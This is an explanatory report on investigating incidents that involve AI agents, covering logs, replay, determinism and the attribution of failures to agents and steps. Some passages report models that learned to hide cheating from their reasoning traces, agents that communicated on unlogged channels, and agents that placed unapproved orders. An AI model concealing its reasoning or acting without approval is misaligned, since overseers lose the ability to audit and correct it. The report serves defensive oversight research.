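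A log of model calls doesn't show what happened when a tool ran. Zhao and colleagues' example uses the log of a mail server that every external email must pass through. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* places separate monitors on the agent's tool connections, the commands it runs and the files it changes, then scores the agent's own account against what the monitors recorded.

Two firms that deal with each other already have part of this arrangement, provided neither can alter the other's log. If Firm A recorded an offer to buy 600 chips and Firm B recorded the same offer as 60, at least one record is wrong. Comparing logs does not help with steps inside one firm, or with channels that nobody logs, like the message board that agents improvised in July. Zhao and colleagues accept that even independent records cannot prove that every action appears in at least one of them.

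### What current systems record

Most existing agent logs contain less than the sample record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. The logging systems it compared usually captured each agent's local actions, such as calls to models and tools. They recorded reasoning, permissions and interactions between agents less consistently. Most logged from inside the agent's own software, and only a few also recorded from outside it. These are research systems, so commercial practice may differ.

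Nian and colleagues found that traces rarely represented retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as identifiable stages. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any protection against undetected changes. Shah and Kathrotia describe another study, in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that checks for rule-breaking. The logs never included timestamps and rarely included approvals. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it lacked the information to distinguish them from attacks.

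*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that these gaps exist because traces mainly help developers reproduce failures and score tasks. A trace can be complete for those purposes without showing who authorised a message.

Common formats could help firms join their logs. Many companies monitor software using formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. Those fields would fill several rows of the sample record. But operators have to switch on the recording of message text, system instructions and tool definitions. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. They list no field for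 approvals or delegation. They are also unfinished, and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, advises companies to expect further changes.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the missing fields matter. They ran 240 multi-step episodes, half of them with inserted faults such as a summary that dropped a user's constraint or an approval that an agent used twice. They tried to detect each fault, and find the step where it began, from three kinds of log.

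| Log | Faults detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours their design because they chose faults that its fields could reveal, so it does not show that investigators would find 98% of faults in real incidents. Their test of removing fields from the full record is more informative. Without the links showing where each piece of text came from, the share of faulty steps found dropped to 48.3%.

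### The cost of storing and reading

A rough calculation suggests that cost is a poor reason to leave text out of the records. Suppose a thousand agents each take a thousand steps in a day, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of new text at about four bytes per token. Suppose also that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and that an AI system can read a million tokens for $2. These figures are illustrative, but a record without its text takes 524 bytes, the average that Shah and Kathrotia measured.

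| Item | Amount for one day | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Records without the text | 0.5 GB | $0.01 a month |
| All new text | 8 GB | $0.16 a month |
| A full copy of each agent's 5 GB environment every tenth step | 500,000 GB | $10,000 a month |
| Only the changes at those steps, at 50 MB each | 5,000 GB | $100 a month |
| One reading of all the new text by an AI system | 2 billion tokens | $4,000 |

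At these prices, reading the text once costs as much as storing it for about two thousand years. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around fifty years of full-time work to read it.

The figure for text is based on a log that stores each passage once and afterwards refers to it by an identifier. If the log instead kept the model's entire input at every step, averaging 100,000 tokens, a day's text would take up 400 GB, which would still cost only $8 a month to store.

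Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand recorded steps take up about half a megabyte as text records, but hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes with full screenshots. An investigator usually can't recreate a missing screenshot, though, because the page or window has changed.

It therefore makes sense to keep all text by default and copy environments selectively, for example before an agent changes a shared file or takes an action it cannot undo. The links between records would also let an investigator start from Firm B's order and read the few dozen entries that led to it, instead of searching a million.

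Writing the records hardly slows agents down. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the median delay was below a tenth of a millisecond for every type of record, not counting checks that need another call to a model. Privacy may be a bigger problem, since full logs can contain passwords and personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, can partly address this by erasing old contents while keeping the hash chain valid.

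### Reasoning traces as evidence

Reasoning traces are text, so they are easy to store. Deciding how much to believe them is harder. *Hearsay* notes that an outside log of an agent's words proves that the agent produced them, not that they are true. If Firm B's agent had written "Firm A wants us to buy 4,000", the trace would be good evidence that it wrote this, but the message record would show that Firm A had asked it to buy 400.

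A trace may also misrepresent how the agent reached its decision, as Ezell and colleagues note, citing a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. For example, an agent might choose a supplier because it came first in a list, then give a plausible explanation based on delivery times.

Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models strongly penalised during training for writing about cheating could learn to hide it. So a trace with no mention of cheating is reassuring only if the developer did not train the model to avoid mentioning it. Developers should record whether they trained the model this way in the documentation they keep for investigators.

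A specific plan in a trace is usually better evidence than an omission. If an agent writes that it will copy a password, use it on another server and delete the file, and separate logs show those three actions in that order, the trace probably reflects what guided the agent. But a message from another agent may have influenced the decision even if the trace never mentions it.

Wang and colleagues describe tools that reconstruct a plausible version of an agent's reasoning from its inputs and outputs when nobody has kept the original. Investigators should label this text as inference, because readers could easily mistake it for something the agent wrote. When agents from two firms interact, each firm normally holds only its own agent's trace, so an investigator with access to one firm will see the reasoning behind only one side of the conversation.

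A trace is most useful for suggesting what to test. If Firm B's agent wrote that it had accepted a price because Firm A was in a hurry, an investigator could remove the message about the hurry, run the agent again and see whether it still accepts.

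## Replay and determinism

To test whether one message changed an agent's decision, investigators first have to recreate the conditions just before the agent read it. Engineers call several ways of doing this "replay", but these methods prove different things.

### Four kinds of replay

The table applies each kind to the invented chip order, in which Firm B's agent bought 400 chips after reading a message from Firm A's agent.

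| Kind of replay | What the investigator does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Displays the recorded results, or feeds them back to the scaffold, without running the model | What the record contains, and whether the scaffold sends the same order when it receives the same text |
| Re-execution | Runs the same model and software again on the recorded inputs | Whether those inputs are enough to produce the recorded order |
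| Fresh sampling | Runs the model many times from the same point and lets it choose anew | How often an agent in that position places the order |
| Simulation with substitute actors | Lets another model, a program or a person stand in for Firm A's agent | Whether the suspected mechanism could have led to the order |

The strictest test of a record is to run the model again on the recorded inputs. If it writes the same 500 words, probably no one altered them in the log, because a forger would have needed to find inputs that lead to the forged text. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the log may be wrong or incomplete, or the model may have written different text from the same inputs.

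Fresh sampling shows how typical the event was, though it can't confirm a record. If the agent places the order in 19 of 20 new runs, the situation probably explains the order. If it does so in only one, the original run was unusual, and a repair may seem to work on the next try even if it had no effect.

Simulation gives the weakest evidence about a particular incident. It can show only that an explanation is possible, as Aldrich and colleagues' simulation of the flash crash did.

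A product's labels may not show which kind of replay it offers. In September 2026, *NovaFabric*'s description included an "exact" mode that reran a recorded agent and refused to start if, for example, the original software was unavailable. A month later, the "exact" mode ran nothing and only reported whether a run met the requirements.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

Programmers have long combined playback with re-execution. Most of what a program does follows from its inputs, so a tool only has to record what could differ on the next run, such as network data, the time and random numbers. During replay, the tool supplies these from the record and the program recomputes the rest. For the bidding program that always adds 3%, a recording would need only the rival's bids.

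The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, works this way. A program with several threads (parts that run at the same time) can behave differently depending on the order in which they run, so rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches. A programmer can then step through the same crash repeatedly, even backwards.

The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs across many servers, use a method called deterministic simulation testing. They run a whole cluster of servers inside a single process, with a simulated network, disks and clocks. One starting number, the seed, determines every random choice, including which messages arrive late and which machines fail. When a test goes wrong, the developers can reproduce the failure by running the same seed again.

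With a simulator like this, AWS might have been able to repeat its October 2025 race condition on demand, once a test had found the right order of steps. But a simulator works only if it controls every source of randomness in the system, and engineers rarely build systems that allow this.

### Recording an agent's run

A replay tool can record the model's answers along with the agent's other inputs. During replay, it supplies the saved answer each time the scaffold calls the model, so the model does not have to run.

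*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent at each point where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. An investigator can play back the whole run or let some of these steps run live. In one test case, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock mistook the dollar amount for a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. When the researchers played back the model's mistaken instruction but ran a repaired trading tool live, the tool blocked the sale. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per step. The six test cases show that the method works, but they were short and used simulated models, so they don't show how well it would work on a long, messy incident.

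Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, set out four conditions for exactly reconstructing a run by several agents:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
2. The ordinary software always moves to the same next state when it has the same current state, input and recorded result.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agents' state.
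4. The replay supplies a recorded result only after checking that the request has the same content and position as the original, and it also checks the reconstructed steps against the record.

Replay requires the scaffold to be deterministic, but not the model, because the model's answers come from the record. Programmers can easily break this requirement by accident. If the scaffold puts the date from the computer's clock in a prompt, a replay the next day will produce a different prompt.

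Nakajima's event-log system forbids this. Functions in the scaffold must take the time from recorded events and obtain identifiers from a repeatable generator, and they may not reach outside services except through channels that the system records. Nothing enforces these rules while the agent runs. The system catches violations afterwards through a choice of two replay modes:

- Permissive replay rebuilds the run from the log and reuses a recorded answer whenever the request matches. If someone has edited a prompt, so that the request no longer matches, the system calls the model again and logs the new answer.
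- Strict replay runs the functions again, compares every new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference.

A function that reads the clock passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one. Investigators need strict replay to check a record, but permissive replay is more useful for trying out a change, provided they keep the new answers separate from the original evidence.

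Luan and colleagues tested how much a recording helps in reproducing failures, using 536 failed runs from three systems of cooperating agents. They tried to reproduce each failure three times by starting from scratch, then three times by replaying the record up to the point of failure and continuing live. Starting from scratch produced the same failure in 68% of attempts, and replaying the record did so in 81%.

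The recorded part matched exactly every time, so the remaining differences arose after the replay ended or in judging the results. In one case, three attempts continued from identical histories and gave three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it had received too many requests. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its decisions confirmed five mistakes, all missed matches.

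Replaying also helped more when there was more to replay. Most failures happened so early that the replay covered only two or three steps. When it covered nine or more, the advantage over starting again grew to about 26 percentage points. Agents in real incidents often run for hundreds of steps, so recordings may help investigators more than the overall figures suggest.

### Reconstructions that only look the same

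A replay can match everything an agent saw and still differ in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined all 71 failed runs in a set of old records from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for testing agents. Without running the model again, they ran its recorded code in fresh copies of AppWorld and compared the printed outputs, the database changes and the result of AppWorld's automatic tests.

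The outputs, final databases and verdicts all matched in 42 of the 71 runs when the random seed was set once at the start, and in 68 when the random-number generator was reset before every step. Most of this difference was unimportant, because in 25 runs the outputs differed in the text about when a login expired, and in at least 24 of those the final databases and verdicts still matched.

In four other runs, the printed outputs and verdicts matched the originals, but the database tables of users and text messages differed. An investigator who compared only transcripts would have accepted all four as exact copies.

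Matching databases were not enough either. In one case, Liu and Lu compared two reconstructions with the same outputs, databases and verdict, but with random-number generators in different states. When they made the same request for a password reset code in both, they got the same reply, but the apps wrote different data. The difference disappeared once they set both generators to the same state.

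Login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, caused a more practical difference in the same case. The agent's code had logged in 20 times, receiving a new token each time in one reconstruction and the same token every time in the other. The researchers then added a program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. In the reconstruction with different tokens, the first one still worked and the program changed some playlist data. In the other, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app refused the request.

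Liu and Lu studied one old version of one test environment and chose these cases because they were revealing, so they can't say how common such differences are. But such a difference could mislead investigators who reconstruct a run, remove one message and let the agents continue. If the outcome changes, they might attribute the change to the missing message when the real cause was a login token that nobody had compared. They can guard against this by also continuing the reconstruction with nothing removed, to see whether the original outcome returns.

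### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Unlike playback, re-execution depends on the model giving the same answer to the same prompt. A language model scores every token that could come next, and the temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. But models that companies host for many customers often give different answers even at this setting.

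The explanation begins with how computers add. A floating-point number keeps only a limited number of significant digits, which lets it represent both very large and very small values. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the consequence with 0.1 and 1e20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

On paper, both answers are 0.1. In the first calculation, the computer loses the 0.1 when adding it to the huge number, because it has no digits left to store it. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel first. The result of a sum can therefore depend on how the computer groups the numbers.

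A model's scores come from a vast number of sums, run on graphics chips with many cores. To use the chips efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the chip divides up each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a list of four numbers. With one request in the batch, two cores may each add two of the numbers and then combine their results. With four requests, the cores have enough work without splitting sums, so one core adds the whole list from left to right.

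Suppose the list is 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the chip rounds every result to three digits.

| Requests in the batch | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) becomes 100 + 0.8 | 101 |
| Four | 100 + 0.4 becomes 100, and stays 100 after each further 0.4 | 100 |

The exact total is 101.2. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores they can still change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

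An agent's decision can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. If Firm B's agent was almost evenly split between two suppliers, an unrelated burst of traffic could have changed which one it chose.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on the same chip and got an identical result every time. This is evidence against the explanation engineers often give for varying answers, that a chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests together, but each customer controls only their own request.

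*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found the same repeatability when the hardware, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed fixed. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the output, but the words in those requests never affected it. An operator might therefore be able to reproduce an answer by logging the size of each batch, without keeping other customers' text.

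### Deterministic modes and their cost

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

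The laboratory fixed this by rewriting the parts of the software that add up lists, so that they group the numbers the same way whatever the batch size. Engineers call such software batch-invariant. With the new version, all 1,000 answers were the same. But it was slower, because the chip could no longer divide the work in whichever way was quickest. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new version, or 42 after some improvements.

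Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default. SGLang can also repeat answers above temperature zero, because a seed fixes the random choices. vLLM's mode is also off by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature and lists the models developers have tested it on.

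These modes don't always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a deterministic system as one that produces bit-for-bit identical scores whenever the model, setup, prompt and random seed are the same. They varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four deterministic configurations they tested passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every type with Gemma 3 4B.

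Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so an operator should check the exact model and settings before relying on the mode. A difference in scores doesn't always change the text. The researchers built their own system, Vosti, and proved mathematically that such variations cannot affect the scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a server vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant software reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for a deterministic answer could slow every request in the batch. Their server produced 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the eleven required a deterministic answer.

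Newer methods lose less speed. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at normal speed. For only the requests that need it, the system then checks the text under fixed conditions and redoes any part that fails. CoRun adds dummy entries to the batch to keep its size constant while the model generates text, and produced 15% to 324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant software. *Detent* (2026) keeps batch-invariant software but aims to run it at close to normal speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large Chinese model, reports that the model's developers made both training and operation deterministic with minimal loss of speed.

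Still, most operators probably shouldn't use these modes just to help a future investigator. A stored transcript already preserves exactly what the model wrote, and storing text costs very little. Determinism mainly lets anyone with the model and the recorded inputs check whether the model produces the text in the transcript. This would be valuable after a serious incident in which the operator had a reason to alter its logs. Determinism may be worthwhile for high-risk agents, and operators can more easily limit it to those agents with methods that apply it to selected requests.

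Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) go further in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. They think engineers should ask which differences between two runs affect later steps, rather than whether the runs produce identical text. Two agents that word the same order for chips differently have still bought the same chips. The rule is sensible for designing a process, because the designer can decide beforehand what counts as a difference. An investigator often can't, as the AppWorld login tokens show.

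### The order in which agents act

Even if the models were perfectly deterministic, the order of events could still vary. In the chip example, Firm B's buying agent reads a shared order form and then submits an order for 400. Another agent changes the form to count packs of ten and then posts a note about the change, which the buying agent doesn't read. Each agent takes its two steps in a fixed order, but the four steps together can happen in six different orders.

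| Order of steps | Chips delivered |
|---|---|
| Read, submit, change, note | 400 |
| Read, change, submit, note | 4,000 |
| Read, change, note, submit | 4,000 |
| Change, read, submit, note | 400 |
| Change, read, note, submit | 400 |
| Change, note, read, submit | 400 |

The order goes wrong when the change comes after the buying agent has read the form but before it submits. If the change comes before the agent reads the form, the agent sees the new unit and orders 40 packs. Even if both models always gave the same response to the same input, Firm B would still sometimes receive ten times too many chips.

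Each possible mixture is called an interleaving, and the number of interleavings grows extremely fast. Two agents with ten steps each have 20! / (10! × 10!), or 184,756, where 20! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20. Three such agents have 30! / (10! × 10! × 10!), or about 5.6 trillion. Trying them all at one per second would take about two days for two agents and about 176,000 years for three. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the number of possible interleavings there is far larger still.

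Many interleavings of the agents' steps lead to the same result, because most steps don't affect each other. Investigators still can't realistically find the right interleaving by trial and error, so the agents' software has to record it. Knowing which events depended on which narrows the possibilities but may not leave just one, so Luan and colleagues store both these dependencies and the order in which events happened.

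For an exact replay, it is enough to know the order in which steps reached each shared resource, such as a file, a message queue or a bank balance, and the order in which each agent received its messages. A complete order across all the agents is unnecessary because two agents working on separate files can run in either order without changing the result. This makes recording much easier, since the software that manages each file can number the reads and changes to it. The replay software must then make the agents take their steps in the recorded order. Chronicle can't yet enforce this order for tools that run in parallel, and it can miss a change of order if each step still happens the same number of times.

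### Outside services and people

Some participants can't take part in a rerun. A supplier may have closed, a website may have changed, and a manager who approved an order in May can't approve it again in November without knowing what happened next.

A replay can use recorded answers as long as the agent asks the same questions. If Firm B's agent originally asked a supplier for its delivery date but asks for a discount during the replay, the record has no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting a rule in advance for requests that don't match the record. The replay could stop, send the new request to the real supplier, or let a substitute answer. Stopping keeps the evidence clean but ends the test. Asking the real supplier mixes today's conditions with those of the incident, and using a substitute turns the rest of the run into a simulation.

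Actions with lasting effects cause another problem. If an agent created a customer account during the original run, the replay can supply the recorded confirmation message, but the account won't exist, so any later step that needs it will fail. Luan and colleagues say the investigator must restore the outside system from a saved copy, or reset it and safely perform the action again. Either could work for a database that Firm B owns. If the action was a payment or an email that has already reached another company, the investigator has to use a copy of the service or accept a gap in the replay.

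These gaps matter most when agents deal with many outsiders. With good records, an investigator could probably rerun a team of agents that edited one company's code. If the agents had negotiated with twenty suppliers, an exact rerun would work only as long as every agent asked the same questions as it did originally.

### Should developers preserve old models?

Re-execution and fresh sampling both need the original model. The name in a log may not identify it, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Luan and colleagues asked an online service for "deepseek-v4-flash", but their records do not confirm which version answered. NovaFabric treats sending the same prompt to a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can't run even that experiment unless someone has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that define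 the model. An investigator who tries a newer model instead is running a simulation with a substitute, which may lack the behavior that caused the harm.

The cost of storage is not a good reason to delete a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At an illustrative price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping one copy costs $40 a month. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Other developers could reasonably do the same, and include internal models that act on real systems. A short retention period would miss cases that surface late, as Navinder Sarao's did.

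The best argument against preserving weights is that someone might steal them, or that the model itself is dangerous. Developers may withdraw a model because it did something alarming, which is also when investigators most want to test it. Encrypting the weights, as OpenAI did with the main model from July 2026, reduces the danger and still allows later tests. Investigators could then run an agreed set of tests on isolated machines. This would carry some risk, but much less than the model's daily use did.

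A model's weights alone aren't enough to re-execute a run exactly. CoRun guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same division of work between chips. Developers would need to preserve the software too, and the chips will eventually go out of production. Fresh sampling should remain usable for longer, because small rounding differences can change a single answer but probably have little effect on how often an agent makes a given choice over hundreds of runs.

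### What an exact rerun leaves out

Suppose Firm B has kept the model, the software, every input and the order of every step, so investigators can rerun the purchase exactly. Each time, 4,000 chips arrive. The investigators now know that their record is complete enough to reproduce the event, and they can stop the rerun at any step to examine it.

Investigators who rerun the incident exactly still don't know why it happened, because the rerun includes Firm A's message, the changed form, the unread note and the manager's approval without showing which of them mattered. An exact rerun of the 2010 flash crash wouldn't settle the dispute over its cause either. To find out what mattered, investigators have to change something and run the episode again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses replay this way, returning an agent to a chosen step so that investigators can change that step.

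## Finding which agent made the difference

Investigators who want to rerun an episode with one part changed must decide which part to change and what result would count as a difference. Both decisions are difficult when several agents contributed to the harm and any of them might choose differently in the rerun.

### Three cases for the but-for test

The but-for test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Three small cases, each with two agents, show where the test works and where it fails.

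- **Both needed.** Agent A asks to pay a fraudulent invoice and Agent B approves it. The bank pays only if both act, so without either agent the money would have stayed in the account. Both pass the test.
- **Either sufficient.** A and B email the same confidential price list to the same rival at the same moment. Without either email, the rival would still have received the list from the other agent, so neither passes. Philosophers call this overdetermination.
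- **One forestalling the other.** A deletes a customer database at 10:00. B sends the same command at 10:01 and finds nothing to delete. Without A's command, the database would still have been gone by 10:02, so A fails the test even though its command did the deleting. This is preemption.

The test gives a sensible answer for the invoice, but it finds no cause for the leak and clears the agent that deleted the database.

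The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known solution in the early 2000s. Their theory of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, lets an investigator hold some facts fixed while removing the suspected cause. In the database case, B's command deleted nothing. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes A's command, the database survives, so A's command was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes B's command a cause, because A's command had already deleted everything.

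The cause of the leak is still disputed, even between versions of the theory. The 2005 version lets the investigator suppose that B never sent its email. The leak would then depend on A's email, so A's email counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does B's. Halpern's 2015 revision lets the investigator hold facts fixed only as they actually were. Since both emails were sent, this version counts neither as a cause alone, but it does count the two together as one.

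Another dispute concerns agents that did nothing. If a third agent could have cancelled the payment, the loss depended on its inaction, and equally on the inaction of every other agent with the same access. Halpern and others have proposed considering what is normal, so that an agent whose job was to check payments counts as more of a cause than one that merely could have checked them. That seems reasonable, but it makes the cause depend partly on the firm's rules about who should do what.

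The verdict also depends on which facts the investigator has. If a log lists both deletion commands but not what each one deleted, the database case looks much like the leak.

With more agents, overdetermination becomes more likely. Suppose a server fails if it receives six or more requests at once, and ten agents each send one. The server would still fail if any single agent were removed. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 to count how many other things would have to change before one agent's act mattered. Here, four other agents would have to stay silent, so each agent scores 1/(4 + 1), or one fifth. They called this score a degree of responsibility, though it measures an agent's share in causing the harm and does not determine who is accountable for it.

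### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose Firm B's buying agent placed an order without its manager's approval, just after Firm A's agent told it that a discount was about to end. Investigators restore the buying agent to the moment before it read this message, then run it 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. The agent places an unapproved order in 60 of the runs with the message and 15 of the runs without it.

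The difference in rates is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A standard formula gives the 95% interval:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100)

That is 0.45 ± 0.12, or about 0.33 to 0.57, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

A single rerun without the message would have revealed much less. The agent behaves properly in 85% of runs without the message, so the rerun would probably end well and the investigators might blame the message. But the agent also behaves properly in 40% of runs with the message, so a single rerun would end well that often even if removing the message had no effect. Three reruns in a row would all end well about 6% of the time.

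The 200 runs are good evidence about the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to choose each action in a given situation. In this situation, the message makes an unapproved order much more likely. The runs do not show whether the message made the difference in the incident itself, because the agent might have placed the order anyway.

They do narrow the possibilities. Suppose chance had already settled how each of 100 runs would end with the message and without it. Sixty end in harm with the message, and 15 end in harm without it. At most 15 of the 60 would have ended in harm either way, so the message made the difference in at least 45 of them, or 75%. It could have made the difference in all 60 if the 15 runs that end in harm without the message are among the other 40. In those 15 runs, the message would have prevented an unapproved order, which is odd but possible.

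So if the original run was typical, the chance that the message made the difference is between 75% and 100%, ignoring sampling error. More reruns would make the lower figure more precise but would still leave a range. Reusing the original random numbers may not help either. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that this is hard once the text in the two versions diverges, because the same numbers then apply to different choices.

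Removing a message also shortens the agent's input and removes any sign that somebody wrote to the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe two controls for this. Investigators can substitute a harmless message of the same length, or keep the words and change the apparent sender. In one experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as the model's own thought.

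A restored agent may also differ from the original in ways that nobody compared, as with the AppWorld login tokens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies from each of 24 saved states and continued them with a fixed script. In their main test, copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved states didn't include the original run's position in a sequence of random numbers. The differences never changed the final score.

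Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Investigators would need nearly 400 runs of each version to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 50%. In an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, they would also have about 700 agents to test. Even if none of these agents made a difference alone, testing each one against a 95% interval would produce about 35 false alarms. It would be more practical to first remove something the agents shared, such as their message board, and see whether the attack still happens.

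### Asking a model to name the step

Because reruns are expensive, many researchers use a model to read the transcript of a failed run and identify where it went wrong. The Who&When benchmark (2025) established this approach. It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best early method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

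Results have improved a lot since then. The highest score of 2026 appears to come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose system identified the right step in 52.7% of cases and the right agent in 72.3%. The system maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The system identified step 16 as the mistake, as the experts had.

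*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer through the points where agents handed work to each other. The system scored 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with the much smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, so the stronger model did not help. On LongRCA, a set of runs averaging 156 steps, it scored at most 23.6%.

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error. The table compares these systems with those in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark of planted errors, and TraceElephant, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), contains natural failures.

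| System | Who&When | Planted errors (Who&When Pro) | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% | not reported |
| CoLFA | 46.7% | not reported | 23.6% (LongRCA) |
| ReCast | 41.6% | 91.4% | 27% to 36% (TraceElephant) |
| RecordRoute | not reported in full | 90.9% | 27.1% (TraceElephant) |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different samples and some gave their system the correct answer to the original task. But the gap between the scores for planted and natural errors is too large to ignore. RecordRoute ranks steps by their words and word fragments, without following the agents' reasoning. Its success suggests that planted errors leave traces in the wording that natural errors often lack.

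Length probably explains part of the gap as well. The planted failures have about six steps to choose from on average, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, so the right step is easier to guess. Duan and colleagues also had 6,257 planted failures for training and testing, but only 218 from TraceElephant. Either way, a score of 90% on planted errors is weak evidence of how well a system would do on a real incident.

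### What a single label assumes

Most of these benchmarks accept one agent and one step as the answer. Jin and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest decisive error, which makes it unique "by definition". This definition fits the first two cases poorly. For the fraudulent invoice, the request and the approval are both decisive errors, and the request gets the label only because it came first. For the leaked price list, correcting either email alone would not prevent the leak, so there is no decisive error to label.

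Researchers can avoid such cases by filtering their data. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which trains a system to find the responsible agent, keeps only runs that contain a single error. Researchers who plant errors know what they changed, but not always what caused the failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) labels the planted error as decisive whenever the run fails, although some of those runs might have failed without it.

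Human labels have problems too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and found 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts with different mistakes in each. In five, the fault lay between agents. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear mistake at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the clear labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable answers.

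Luan and colleagues had three people independently label each of the 536 failures they studied. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases, but they agreed on the complete diagnosis, including the type of error, in only 39%.

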